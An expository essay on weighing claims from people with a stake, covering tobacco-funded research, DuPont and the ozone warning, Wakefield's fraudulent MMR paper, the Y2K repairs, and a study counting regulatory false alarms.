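A company can get a flattering result without falsifying anything by choosing a weak comparison. Suppose a new drug helps 50 per cent of patients, while an older rival helps 55 per cent at its full dose and 40 per cent at half dose. A company that tests its drug against the half dose will get the better result, even in a perfectly randomised and blinded trial. Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, accuse the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds of something similar in a study of smoke exposure in 16 cities. They say the study mixed workplaces that restricted smoking with ones that did not, which helped the industry argue that people breathed little smoke at work compared with at home. On their reading of the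 same data, smoke-free policies would halve the total exposure of people who live with smokers.

Sponsors can also choose what to measure. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared cholesterol-lowering statins with each other or with other drugs. All but three reported only surrogate outcomes, which are measurements, such as cholesterol levels, that stand in for what patients care about, such as heart attacks. Even in a flawless trial, a drug could lower cholesterol more than its competitor but be no better at preventing heart attacks. About half of the trials disclosed no industry funding, so the reliance on surrogate outcomes was common across the field and can't be blamed on sponsors alone.

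The tobacco companies went further and chose which subjects scientists would study. Their law firms paid for research on genetic factors in lung disease and on the effects of stress and low-protein diets. The companies' research committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, funded many projects that were only remotely related to smoking and health. In a 1989 survey, only one in six of the scientists the council funded said their research had anything to do with understanding smoking and health, although most of those surveyed believed that smoking caused serious disease. The scientists may all have done honest work, but research of this kind helped draw attention away from cigarettes.

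Bias from unpublished research is the hardest kind to detect, because each published paper can be sound. Philip Morris bought a German laboratory in 1970. According to Bero, the laboratory's coordinator sent its findings to executives in the United States, who decided which ones to release. The laboratory found that smoke drifting off a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales, but this was not published. A study suggesting a link between lung cancer and green tea was published, and a reviewer assessing its quality could not have learned from it that other findings were withheld.

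The same problem can arise within a single paper. In the 1990s three tobacco companies paid for a Japanese study meant to show that earlier research on smokers' spouses had misclassified people. P. N. Lee, a consultant to the industry, published it as sole author. Eiji Yano, one of the original Japanese investigators, had kept the data. As Bero recounts, Yano later reported that the published analysis left out data that did not support the companies' argument, and that the full data changed the conclusion.

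Publishing a trial's plan in advance makes some of this harder, but the sponsor can still choose a design that favours its product. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 90 per cent of industry-sponsored trials whose full protocol was available and in 84 per cent of the rest, but that difference could easily be chance. The gap was larger between trials funded by industry alone, where 92 per cent favoured the sponsor, and those with mixed funding, where 80 per cent did. These rates are probably higher than for drug trials in general, since researchers tend to cite successes.

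### Sponsored work that was right

These figures are all averages across many studies, but a reader with one paper needs to know whether that paper is right. Lee, the consultant who published the Japanese study, had also written a 1986 paper on passive smoking. His new data covered only 47 married non-smokers with lung cancer. He estimated that people married to smokers had 1.1 times the risk of other non-smokers, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 2.4. Peto and Doll (1986) pointed out in *Passive smoking* that such a result could neither show an effect nor rule out a substantial one. *The Times* nevertheless ran the headline "passive smoking: no significant danger", and a body funded by the tobacco industry quickly exploited it.

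The same paper pooled all the published studies and estimated an increase in risk of about 30 per cent. Peto and Doll (1986) replied to Lee that December, in *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply*, and noted that this fitted their own estimate of 20 to 50 per cent. A reader who had dismissed the paper because of its author would have missed a good estimate of the danger. Lee's connection to the industry was still worth knowing, and Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, criticised one of his later books for not revealing it.

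The industry's objections were sometimes sound. When the US Environmental Protection Agency classified passive smoke as a cause of cancer in 1992, the tobacco companies attacked its choice of studies and its statistics. Bero, a critic of the industry, writes that the agency improved its report by revising it in response to valid criticisms, though the volume of comments probably delayed the report.

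She is too quick to dismiss another of their objections, that journals tend not to publish studies that find no effect. She calls it invalid because about a fifth of the peer-reviewed articles on passive smoking reported no statistically significant effect, and because such studies do get published, about two years later than others. Neither fact establishes how many were never published.

More and better data settled the question. A large European study in 1998 found a 16 per cent higher risk of lung cancer among non-smokers married to smokers. In *The Health Effects of Passive Smoking*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2015) reviewed 16 pooled analyses covering 450 studies and found significantly higher risks for 11 diseases and no significant increase for eight others.

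The editors of *PLoS Medicine* went beyond discounting research supported by tobacco companies. *A New Policy on Tobacco Papers* (2010) announced that the journal would no longer consider any of it. A journal can defend this policy as a refusal to lend its name to an industry with a record of hiding results, but it would be a poor rule for deciding what is true, since it would also exclude accurate papers.

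Researchers sometimes disagree even when sponsored work is excluded. A later study examined 826 articles on whether smokers should switch to less harmful products such as e-cigarettes. Industry support strongly predicted a favourable view, but the articles without obvious industry funding were still divided, with 49 per cent against and 41 per cent in favour (UCSF, 2019). Some of their authors may have had undisclosed industry ties. The rest disagreed for other reasons, and settling who was right would require evidence about what happens to smokers who switch.

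## The ozone warning and the motives on both sides of it

In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in aerosol sprays and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. At first, the makers of CFCs had much the same reason to defend their product as cigarette companies had to keep defending theirs. But by 1986 the largest maker, the American company DuPont, had reason to think it could earn more by replacing CFCs than by selling them, and that year it came out in favour of limits.

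Over those years people questioned the motives of the scientists, of the companies that denied the danger and, eventually, of DuPont when it stopped denying it. Measurements have since shown that CFCs destroy ozone, so we can check how each of these arguments turned out.

### The 1974 hypothesis

According to *There's Money in the Air*, a study of DuPont's strategy by Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), the British scientist James Lovelock found in the early 1970s that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would eventually happen to the CFCs and published their findings in *Nature* in June 1974.

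CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground. They barely dissolve in water, so rain doesn't wash them out, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere passes through them without breaking them up. They therefore drift slowly upward. At heights of 20 to 40 kilometres they meet stronger ultraviolet light, which splits a chlorine atom (Cl) off the molecule. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

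ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine removes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine. The chlorine is a catalyst, which means it drives the reaction without being used up, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

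Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. If companies kept releasing them at the same rate, the amount in the air would reach 10 to 30 times the 1974 level. Because CFCs rise slowly, any damage would keep getting worse for some time after people first detected it. A reader could see from this reasoning that waiting for a measured loss was risky, whoever recommended it.

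They also acknowledged that they had only rough figures for how fast air mixes upward, and that they had left out reactions on the surfaces of particles, about which scientists knew essentially nothing. Such reactions, on icy clouds, later proved central to the ozone loss over Antarctica.

### Objections to the chemistry

The industry's scientific objections were to individual steps of the hypothesis. Skepticblog's *Reflections on another environmental debate* (2012) quotes the atmospheric scientist Harold Schiff, who recalled the companies saying there was no proof that CFCs reached the stratosphere, that they broke apart there, or that the chlorine was destroying ozone. These were fair objections, and researchers could answer them by taking measurements.

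Skepticblog says that scientists disproved all three claims in 1975 and 1976. This overstates the evidence against the last one, since nobody had yet observed a loss of ozone. In 1979, DuPont said that nobody had ever detected ozone depletion. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, lists this statement as an example of denial, though it was accurate at the time.

The forecasts also changed repeatedly. Physics Today's *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere* (1975) reported calculations that releases at the 1972 rate would eventually remove about 7 per cent of the ozone or more. The US National Academy of Sciences gave 7 per cent as the most likely figure in 1976, within a range of 2 to 20. It raised its estimate to 16.5 per cent in 1979, then lowered it to 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. Its 1976 report was ambiguous enough that the *New York Times* told readers the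 Academy recommended a curb on aerosols while the *Washington Post* said it opposed a ban, according to New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2012).

Critics could reasonably conclude that nobody knew the size of the ozone loss. But none of the Academy's ranges included zero, and the true figure could just as easily have been above the estimate as below it.

Masters, a meteorologist who opposes the skeptics, says in *The Skeptics vs. the Ozone Hole* that the Academy's estimates proved far too low. But he compares them with springtime losses near the poles, while the Academy was forecasting a long-term average for the whole world. He puts the global year-round loss in the 1990s at 3 per cent, and by then countries were already phasing out the gases.

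The companies also campaigned publicly against the theory. DuPont bought full-page newspaper advertisements in 1975, and its chairman called the theory "a science fiction tale". Hill & Knowlton, the firm that had run the tobacco industry's research committee, organised an American speaking tour for Richard Scorer, a British expert on air pollution, who called the two chemists "doomsayers". Molina replied that Scorer had never published a scientific paper on the subject. The reply helped people who had to choose whose word to take, but it didn't answer any of Scorer's arguments.

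DuPont also warned that replacing CFCs could cost more than $135 billion in the United States alone. Masters reports that a group of industry experts later estimated the cost at $40 billion for all industrialised countries together.

Unlike the tobacco companies, the CFC makers paid for research on the question in dispute. DuPont had invited other manufacturers to discuss the fate of the gases in 1972, two years before the *Nature* paper. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) says that 19 companies formed a panel that eventually spent at least $20 million on work at universities and government laboratories. It also says that the industry tried behind the scenes to discourage federal funding for ozone research and to blacklist academics who spoke about policy.

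### Attacks on the scientists

A trade magazine suggested in 1975 that competition for research grants influenced the politics of ozone. Scientists do need grants, and a frightening result can attract them. But the charge applied equally to any researcher the industry funded, so it gave readers no reason to prefer either side.

The accusation that Molina and Rowland were exaggerating to win grants was also hard to reconcile with what they did next. In early 1976 they found that chlorine can combine into chlorine nitrate, which might reduce the damage. Their forecast of ozone loss fell from between 7 and 13 per cent to about 7 per cent. Scientists who were exaggerating for grants would have had reason to leave that for someone else to find. A *New York Daily News* editorial nevertheless treated the revision as proof that scientists had been raising a false alarm.

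The best-known attack on Rowland is the claim that he worked for the Soviet Union. Finlayson-Pitts, Blake and Ravishankara (2024), in *Frank Sherwood Rowland*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, mention a suggestion that he was an agent of the KGB, the Soviet security service, but don't say who made it. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Sherwood Rowland scientist in a superhero suit* (2012) attributes it to *Aerosol Age*, a trade publication, and gives Radio Free Europe as its source. Andersen and colleagues rely on the *Los Angeles Times*. The *New York Times* obituary, which the environmental group EDF quotes, reports that the magazine accused both Rowland and Molina of being agents "out to destroy capitalism". EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster* also cites the *New York Times*, but says that the article only implied it.

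All of these are retellings from decades later, and several depend on one another, so five are not much stronger evidence than two. They name the same magazine but differ on whether it made an accusation or only hinted, and on whether it meant one man or both. *Aerosol Age* probably did print something of the kind. None of the accounts offers evidence that the charge was true, and the two chemists thanked the US Atomic Energy Commission as their sponsor in *Nature*.

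The warning hurt Rowland's career. Finlayson-Pitts and colleagues write that invitations to give seminars dried up for almost a decade and that few graduate students applied to work with him. Someone who did not believe the warning would have had less reason to persist through these losses, so his persistence is good evidence that he meant what he said. It is stronger evidence for his later warnings than for the first, because he could not have known in 1974 what he would lose. It remains good evidence even though he eventually gained from the work, sharing a Nobel Prize with Molina and Paul Crutzen in 1995.

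Attacks on motives continued after most scientists had accepted the theory. *The ozone backlash*, an article in *Science*, reported that critics were attacking both researchers' theories and their motives, and that the radio host Rush Limbaugh regularly called ozone depletion a hoax. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours small government, published a claim that NASA had timed a 1992 warning to support its budget requests.

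Some skeptics in those years also made a checkable claim, that the British scientist G. M. B. Dobson had found an ozone hole over Antarctica in the 1950s, which would have meant the later one was natural. Masters explains that Dobson had found less ozone in the Antarctic spring than in the Arctic spring, but that this was the normal Antarctic level, not a hole. Masters also points out that the physicist Fred Singer, who had repeated the claim, ran a think tank that took money from oil companies, but the correction does not depend on that.

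### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above Antarctica had fallen sharply every spring since at least 1981. They blamed CFCs. Andersen and colleagues acknowledge that this went beyond the scientists' evidence, which showed a loss but not its cause. No model had predicted a loss so large or so sudden, and scientists argued over whether chlorine or some natural process was responsible.

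The finding did not depend on one team's honesty. Japanese scientists had already published low readings from Antarctica without seeing their importance. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, argues that NASA or another group would soon have reported the hole if the British had not.

Aircraft flew into the affected region in 1987 and detected unusual amounts of chlorine monoxide, the molecule that forms when chlorine attacks ozone. Researchers would not have expected this if shifting winds alone had thinned the ozone. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone had also fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6 per cent in winter.

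Governments had acted before the proof was complete. They signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production, in September 1987, just before the aircraft results came out, and later strengthened it to require a full phase-out. By 2017 countries had phased out 99 per cent of the substances the treaty controlled. Andersen and colleagues reported that the amounts of these substances in the atmosphere had peaked and begun to fall, and expected the ozone layer to recover by the end of this century if countries kept to the treaty.

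### DuPont changes sides

DuPont promised in its 1975 advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone, but it spent the next decade opposing controls. Smith (1998), who analysed the ethics of the company's conduct, calculates that CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of its sales. They weren't very profitable either. Shoppers had turned against aerosols, and a 1978 American ban on most aerosol uses had eliminated a third of DuPont's CFC business and left the industry with more factories than it needed.

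In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated the effects of rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They concluded that the world should hold production at existing levels. Management agreed, and in September the company publicly supported international limits.

Maxwell and Briscoe find a strong commercial motive behind that decision. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the two main CFCs. The substitutes were also hard to make, so DuPont would face few competitors. At five times the price, a company could sell 40 per cent of its old volume and still double its revenue, although higher production costs would offset part of the gain. But customers would not pay those prices while they could buy CFCs, so the market would not exist unless governments created it.

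DuPont also had a defensive motive. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the US government and won a settlement that required a decision on CFC production by 1986. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* explains that American companies risked being the only ones barred from using the gases unless a treaty bound their European rivals too.

A DuPont official testified that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week in March 1988 when the company decided to stop making CFCs altogether. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe think it proves little, because management had already decided in 1986 that DuPont's future lay with substitutes.

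The profit motive doesn't explain everything. DuPont's scientists had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, and a ban would have helped create a market for them then too, yet the company fought controls until 1986. By then, the ozone hole had been discovered and American rules had become likely. Smith also found that before 1988 DuPont was still spending less than half its usual share of sales on research into substitutes, which would be odd if the company was steering the world toward them.

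The two studies disagree about how hard DuPont pushed for a strong ozone treaty. Smith says it lobbied for a stronger treaty during the negotiations, but her evidence is a remark at a 1990 congressional hearing about something DuPont had said roughly a year earlier, well after the treaty was signed. Maxwell and Briscoe argue, more plausibly, that DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years and accepted the treaty because it was better than stricter rules at home. The company was still calling severe cuts unwarranted in February 1988, according to Smith's own chronology, and changed its mind the next month, after the Ozone Trends Panel reported.

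### The patent story

Skeptics expanded the argument about DuPont's motive into a claim, described by Andersen and colleagues, that chemical companies had invented the ozone problem to replace products whose patents were running out. Toth, writing for the Daily Torch website, says that the government began banning Freon, DuPont's brand of CFC, in 1978 in favour of a newer coolant, HFC-134a, and that DuPont's patent expired in 1979.

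According to Smith, the CFC patents expired in the 1940s. The 1978 ban, which hurt DuPont, covered aerosols and other non-essential uses but not refrigerators. DuPont's large HFC-134a factory opened only in the early 1990s. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents played no part in the 1986 decision. Their denial is weak evidence because they had an interest in making it, but the dates don't depend on their word.

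The theory is also wrong about the order of events. University chemists proposed the hypothesis in 1974, and DuPont resisted controls for twelve years. During that time the industry's research money came from companies that would have liked the hypothesis to be false, so any bias from that money should have made CFCs look safer.

### Judging the motive arguments

DuPont's reading of the science changed with its business interests. In 1975 it stressed the uncertainties. By 1991, after investing heavily in substitutes, it was stressing the danger of delay and urging the US government to phase out CFCs faster. Anyone who believed in ozone depletion mainly because "even DuPont admits it" should have become less sure on learning that the company stood to profit from the substitutes, but someone who relied on the aircraft measurements had no reason to change their mind, because DuPont's profit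 motive could not have affected the amount of chlorine monoxide over Antarctica.

The motive arguments on each side can be sorted by the four conclusions such an argument may aim at.

| Conclusion | The scientists wanted grants or served Moscow | The manufacturers denied the danger to protect sales | DuPont backed controls to sell substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is false | Wrong. CFCs destroy ozone. | The denial was false, but measurements showed that, not the motive. | Wrong, for the same chemical reasons. |
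| The speaker's word is weak evidence | Of little use, since others could check the calculations. | Right. They would probably have denied a real danger too. | Right. It stood to gain from controls. |
| The speaker is insincere | Unsupported. They lowered their own estimate, and Rowland kept warning at a cost. | Unproven as a general charge. Some of the doubts were reasonable in 1975. | Mostly unsupported. Its own scientists had privately found a danger. |
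| The policy would benefit the speaker | Possible, through research funding. | Right. Delay protected their sales. | Largely right, though it gained less than it had hoped. |

People now make the DuPont argument about AI companies that ask for regulation. In DuPont's case, the argument was most useful for judging which rules to adopt. The company wanted to replace CFCs with related chemicals it could sell, including HCFCs, which also damage ozone, though less. It told Congress to be skeptical of claims that other technologies were ready for every use. Legislators could accept the chemistry and still treat that advice as a sales pitch, and to some extent they did. In 1990 Congress restricted HCFCs and taxed the windfall profits that companies could make as CFCs became scarce.

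The advice turned out to be poor. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions, or to make boards that needed no cleaning, before DuPont had a substitute to sell them. By 2017 only about 15 per cent of the uses that had depended on ozone-depleting substances had switched to HFCs, fluorinated substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases.

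Chemours, DuPont's successor in the business after a 2015 spin-off, had the same kind of motive a generation later. The Intercept (2018) used government records to show that Chemours executives met the head of the Environmental Protection Agency in 2017 to discuss the company's newest coolants. Chemours had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in them and, according to the report, wanted the agency's help in holding off more environmentally friendly alternatives.

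## Two warnings by interested parties, the MMR vaccine and the year 2000 bug

In February 1998, the British researcher Andrew Wakefield and 12 colleagues published a paper in the medical journal the *Lancet* suggesting a link between autism and the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Around the same time, consultants were selling repairs for a computer date fault that many people feared would cause widespread failures when the year 2000 began. Wakefield and the consultants both stood to gain if others believed the warnings, and neither disaster happened. The vaccine did not cause autism. The date fault was real, but people still disagree about how much harm it would have done without the repairs.

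### Wakefield's 12 children

Wakefield and his colleagues reported that the parents of eight of the 12 children blamed the vaccine. In those eight, behaviour first changed 6.3 days after the injection on average, and always within 14 days. In a video for broadcasters, Wakefield said he wanted separate vaccines to replace the combined one.

Children receive the vaccine at about the age when parents first notice signs of autism, so the timing can be a coincidence even though it sounds striking. Suppose a country vaccinates a million children, and 600 of them develop autism for reasons unrelated to the vaccine. If the first signs are equally likely to appear on any day in the two years around the injection, 11 or 12 of those children will show them in the two weeks after it. Anyone who looked for such children could find enough for a paper.

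*How the case against the MMR vaccine was fixed* (Deer, 2011) reports that Richard Barr, a lawyer who hoped to sue the vaccine's makers, hired Wakefield two years before Wakefield's paper appeared and eventually paid him £435,643 plus expenses. Barr sent his clients a newsletter that listed symptoms and offered to put affected families in touch with Wakefield. Anti-vaccine campaigners referred other parents to him.

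Wakefield also had business plans. *How the vaccine crisis was meant to make money* (Deer, 2011) describes a patent he filed for a single measles vaccine eight months before his paper came out, and a proposed company whose diagnostic tests would bring in up to £72.5 million a year. Barr eventually paid £50,000 of public legal aid money for the research. The payments passed through a hospital charity, and the paper's funding statement named only the charity.

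Deer, a journalist, had reasons besides the money to be suspicious. In September 2003, the mother of one of the children told him that her son's troubles had begun about six months after his vaccination, which matched no case in the paper. He could not check her account against the medical records, because they were confidential and the lawsuit also gave them legal protection.

In February 2004, Deer took his allegations about the lawsuit, the treatment of the children and possible fraud to the *Lancet*. By his account, summarised in Medical Xpress (2011), the medical establishment united to defend Wakefield. But after Deer's first newspaper reports that month, the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, decided to investigate and demanded the children's records. Its hearing lasted 217 days. The council mainly examined whether the research was ethical, but Deer could now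 compare the records with the paper.

| What Wakefield and his colleagues published | What Deer found in the records |
|---|---|
| Nine children had regressive autism, in which a child loses skills | Only one clearly did, and three had no autism diagnosis at all |
| All 12 children had been normal beforehand | At least two had recorded developmental delays before the vaccination |
| The parents of eight children blamed the vaccine | The parents of 11 did |
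| Symptoms began within 14 days in those eight | Across all 11, the interval was up to four months |

Leaving out three families who blamed the vaccine helped Wakefield's case because it removed the longest delays between vaccination and symptoms, and the lawsuit depended on a short delay.

The council's panel found some 30 charges against Wakefield proved, including four of dishonesty, and the council struck him off the medical register in May 2010. The *Lancet* had retracted the paper that February. *BMJ Calls Wakefield's Study Linking MMR Vaccine to Autism 'Fraudulent'* reports that an editorial published alongside Deer's articles called the paper deliberate fraud.

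Deer has interests too, since he sells a book about the affair and a scandal makes a better story than an honest mistake. But readers don't have to rely on his word alone, because the panel went through the same records with the accused doctors and their lawyers present.

The payments gave Wakefield a reason to report a link between the vaccine and autism whether or not he found one, so it was worth having someone with legal powers examine the files. But the payments did not show that any figure in the paper was wrong, and even proof of dishonesty did not settle whether the vaccine causes autism.

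Madsen, Hviid and colleagues (2002) had already provided better evidence on that question in *A Population-Based Study of Measles, Mumps, and Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, which compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children among all those born in Denmark between 1991 and 1998. Of these 537,303 children, 82 per cent had received the vaccine, according to Harder, in *Study exonerates childhood vaccine*. Autism was about equally common in both groups, at less than 0.6 cases per 1,000. At roughly that rate, the vaccinated group would have included about 260 children with autism, and about 260 more if the vaccine had doubled the risk.

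In 2019, Hviid, Hansen and colleagues reported on another 657,461 Danish children in *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* and again found no increase in autism risk. According to WHYY's *A large study provides more evidence that MMR vaccines don't cause autism*, 6,517 of the children had an autism diagnosis. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, notes that the finding of no increased risk held even for children at high risk of autism.

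The first Danish study came out 15 months before Deer's first reports. A parent who read about it could conclude, without having heard of Barr, that the vaccine was very unlikely to cause autism.

People who defended the vaccine also faced attacks on their motives. *Measles 2018*, a commentary, describes how the vaccine industry and academics who supported vaccination were portrayed as profiteers. In *Parents' champions vs. vested interests*, a British interview study, parents judged claims about MMR by whether the speaker seemed to have a stake in them. Parents could not have known about Wakefield's payments until 2004, so judging claims this way was likely to favour him.

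Some later critics of vaccines also failed to disclose their interests. Kern, Geier and colleagues accused other autism researchers of conflicts of interest but, the journal's editors found, had not fully declared their own (*RETRACTED ARTICLE*, 2015). A year earlier, another journal withdrew a paper on MMR and autism and gave two reasons (Hooker, *Retraction*, 2014). The first was that the author's undeclared interests had compromised the peer review. The second, the only one that bears directly on whether his claim was true, was that later reviewers doubted his statistics.

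### The year 2000 bug

Early programmers saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits, so that 1998 became 98. In 2000, a program that worked this way would read the year as 00. It would calculate the age of someone born in 1935 as minus 35 and might not pay her pension.

The New York Review of Books explained before 2000 that the fix was simple in principle. Programmers had to find every two-digit year and put 19 or 20 in front of it. But the dates were hard to find because old programs contained them in many obscure places. It was even harder to know how many of the world's roughly 50 billion embedded microchips, in medical devices, industrial controls and other equipment, would cause trouble.

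Consultants who warned about the year 2000 bug could earn money by fixing it. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in newspapers in 1999 that the danger was overstated. His later analysis, *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005), cites an estimate that the world spent as much as US$500 billion on the problem. Rankin (2000) reported in *Rankin On Thursday* that within a week of the new year some people were calling the scare a conspiracy by consultants. Rankin thought the benefits of the repairs had exceeded the costs.

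Quiggin thinks most of the money was wasted, but he says the consultants took advantage of an existing concern and did not lobby extensively. He puts more weight on managers' fear of blame. A manager who argued for waiting would get little credit if she was right and might face a lawsuit if something broke. Ordering a full repair was safe, because people would credit her efforts if nothing went wrong in January. Umpleby describes a British project manager who expected only small effects but did not tell his superiors, because he needed their support to make the changes. Someone who looked only at who was selling repairs would have missed these incentives.

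Within an hour of midnight in New Zealand and Australia, it was clear that nothing dramatic had happened. The most serious failure reported there was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. A Slovenian magazine also carried the wrong date.

Supporters of the repairs say the quiet shows that the money was well spent, and The Canberra Times reports their view alongside Quiggin's. But where nearly everyone had made repairs, a quiet night was likely whether the original danger was large or small. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a quiet night was 0.9 if the danger had been serious and 1 if it had not. A quiet night then favours the sceptics by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. In a country that had repaired little, the chance might be 0.2 if unrepaired systems were dangerous and 1 if they weren't, which gives a ratio of 5. The outcomes in countries and firms that did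 little are therefore the most informative.

Italy was one of them. Its official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and with months to go the body's head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was. Taskforce 2000, a British group that promoted repairs, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks. Neither country suffered serious failures. Small businesses and schools that had not prepared also reported few or no problems.

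The US President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which had coordinated the American effort, offered several explanations. One was that less prepared countries relied less on advanced technology. Quiggin replies that this can't explain Italy, where computers were widespread, and that countries with older machines should have had more trouble. Another was that these countries could use solutions developed in the United States. That could have been true of software sold worldwide, but is less plausible for programs an Italian bank or ministry had written for itself.

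The Council also suggested that small firms tend not to report problems they fix quickly. In surveys taken before 2000, more than 70 per cent of companies said they had already had glitches, almost none of which the public had noticed. Quiggin takes this as support for his own view, reasoning that if firms could fix faults before anyone noticed, most could have waited for something to fail and repaired it then.

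But Italy had worked on its critical systems, though critics thought the work inadequate. Its lack of major problems in January 2000 is therefore evidence against trying to repair everything, but not against repairing the most important systems. Quiggin makes roughly the same distinction and would have kept a vigorous programme for critical systems.

Quiggin is less convincing when he argues that people could have predicted the outcome by mid-1999. The consultants Gartner Group had estimated that 35 per cent of failures would occur during 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a failure in a critical system in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. But if the expected number for 1999 had been three, the chance of seeing none would still have been 5 per cent, and the forecast for 2000 would have been five or six. Many of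 the early failures were also likely to be in accounting systems, which are poor evidence about industrial controls.

Quiggin took a position on the year 2000 bug before January 2000. In *An echo of Y2K* (2009), he notes that most self-described sceptics of global warming went along with the crowd until that month, then began citing the bug as an example of needless panic. In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the date, he finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that almost nobody published serious peer-reviewed research on how bad the problem was.

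Whether the warning was false depends on which warning is meant. Two-digit dates did cause errors, as the programmers said. Some people predicted that society would collapse, which very probably would not have happened even with much less repair work. Many officials and consultants made a claim between these two, that large-scale repairs were needed to prevent serious disruption. The evidence counts against this claim but doesn't settle it.

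### A count of false alarms

Knowing how often warnings prove false would help us decide how much to discount ones like these. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), written for the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, addressed the narrower question of whether the precautionary principle leads to many needless regulations, as its critics say. The principle holds that governments may act against a suspected danger before they have proof. Hansen and Tickner looked for examples of such regulations, building on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

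They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if regulators took measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. They took that phrase from a scale used in climate science, where it means a confidence of 67 to 95 per cent. They did not count studying a danger or issuing a statement as regulation.

They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. Most came from a few books and articles that criticise regulation. They then checked each case against reviews by international scientific bodies, or against national reviews and journal articles if no international review existed.

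| Category | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | There was a hazard, and people or nature were exposed to it | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | The evidence was uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | Somebody raised the alarm, but no regulator acted | 11 | MMR vaccine |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | The critic considered one danger and left out another | 7 | Nuclear power |
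| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one danger could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | Regulators acted against a danger that was not there | 4 | Saccharin |

The real risks include ozone depletion and lung cancer from passive smoking, both of which critics had listed as false alarms. The accepted false positives were the American cancer warning on saccharin, the US government's reluctance to approve irradiated food, its decision to have extra maize planted in 1971 against a crop disease, and its 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu.

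President Ford ordered that campaign after the flu infected 12 soldiers at a New Jersey base and one died. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a possible link to a rare nerve disease. The flu never came back. At the time, a group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader hinted at a plot to waste taxpayers' money, and two congressmen suggested that vaccine makers would earn huge profits. The programme did turn out to be unnecessary, but the manufacturers would have profited from it even if the epidemic had arrived. An English experiment gave a better reason for doubt. Researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor.

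Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between". The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of environmental regulation, objected on Cambridge Network that under Hansen and Tickner's definition, a campaign's claim can't count as a false alarm until a government acts on it. Under that definition, the false claim linking the MMR vaccine to autism isn't a false positive, even though parents acted on it, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The definition makes sense for judging regulators, but not for judging the people who raise alarms.

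Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised how the earlier paper identified real risks. That paper sometimes accepted a claimed statistical association as a proven cause, or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a measurement. Cox argues that under such rules a danger that doesn't exist can count as real. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort some cases differently. They also wrongly say that suspicion of MMR fell on a mercury preservative, when Wakefield's theory concerned the measles virus.

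Both sides then turned to motives. Hansen and Tickner suggest that a deliberate industry strategy may partly explain the many mistaken claims of false alarm. The Scientific Alliance called the agency "an organisation with a mission" and pointed to its director's links with an environmental charity. Neither point about motives helps to classify any of the 88 cases.

Four cases in 88 is less than 5 per cent. If every undecided case and every unregulated alarm turned out to be baseless, the number would rise to 47, or 53 per cent. Even an exact figure would not show how often warnings prove false, because the researchers started with warnings that somebody had already called false. They left out undisputed warnings and forgotten false alarms.

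### Scoring warnings fairly

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often warnings from people with a stake prove false, compared with other warnings. Hansen and Tickner's list can't provide one because it doesn't record who stood to gain from each alarm. Famous cases can't either. Wakefield comes to mind because a journalist spent years exposing him, but few people remember a paid consultant who correctly warned about a faulty bridge.

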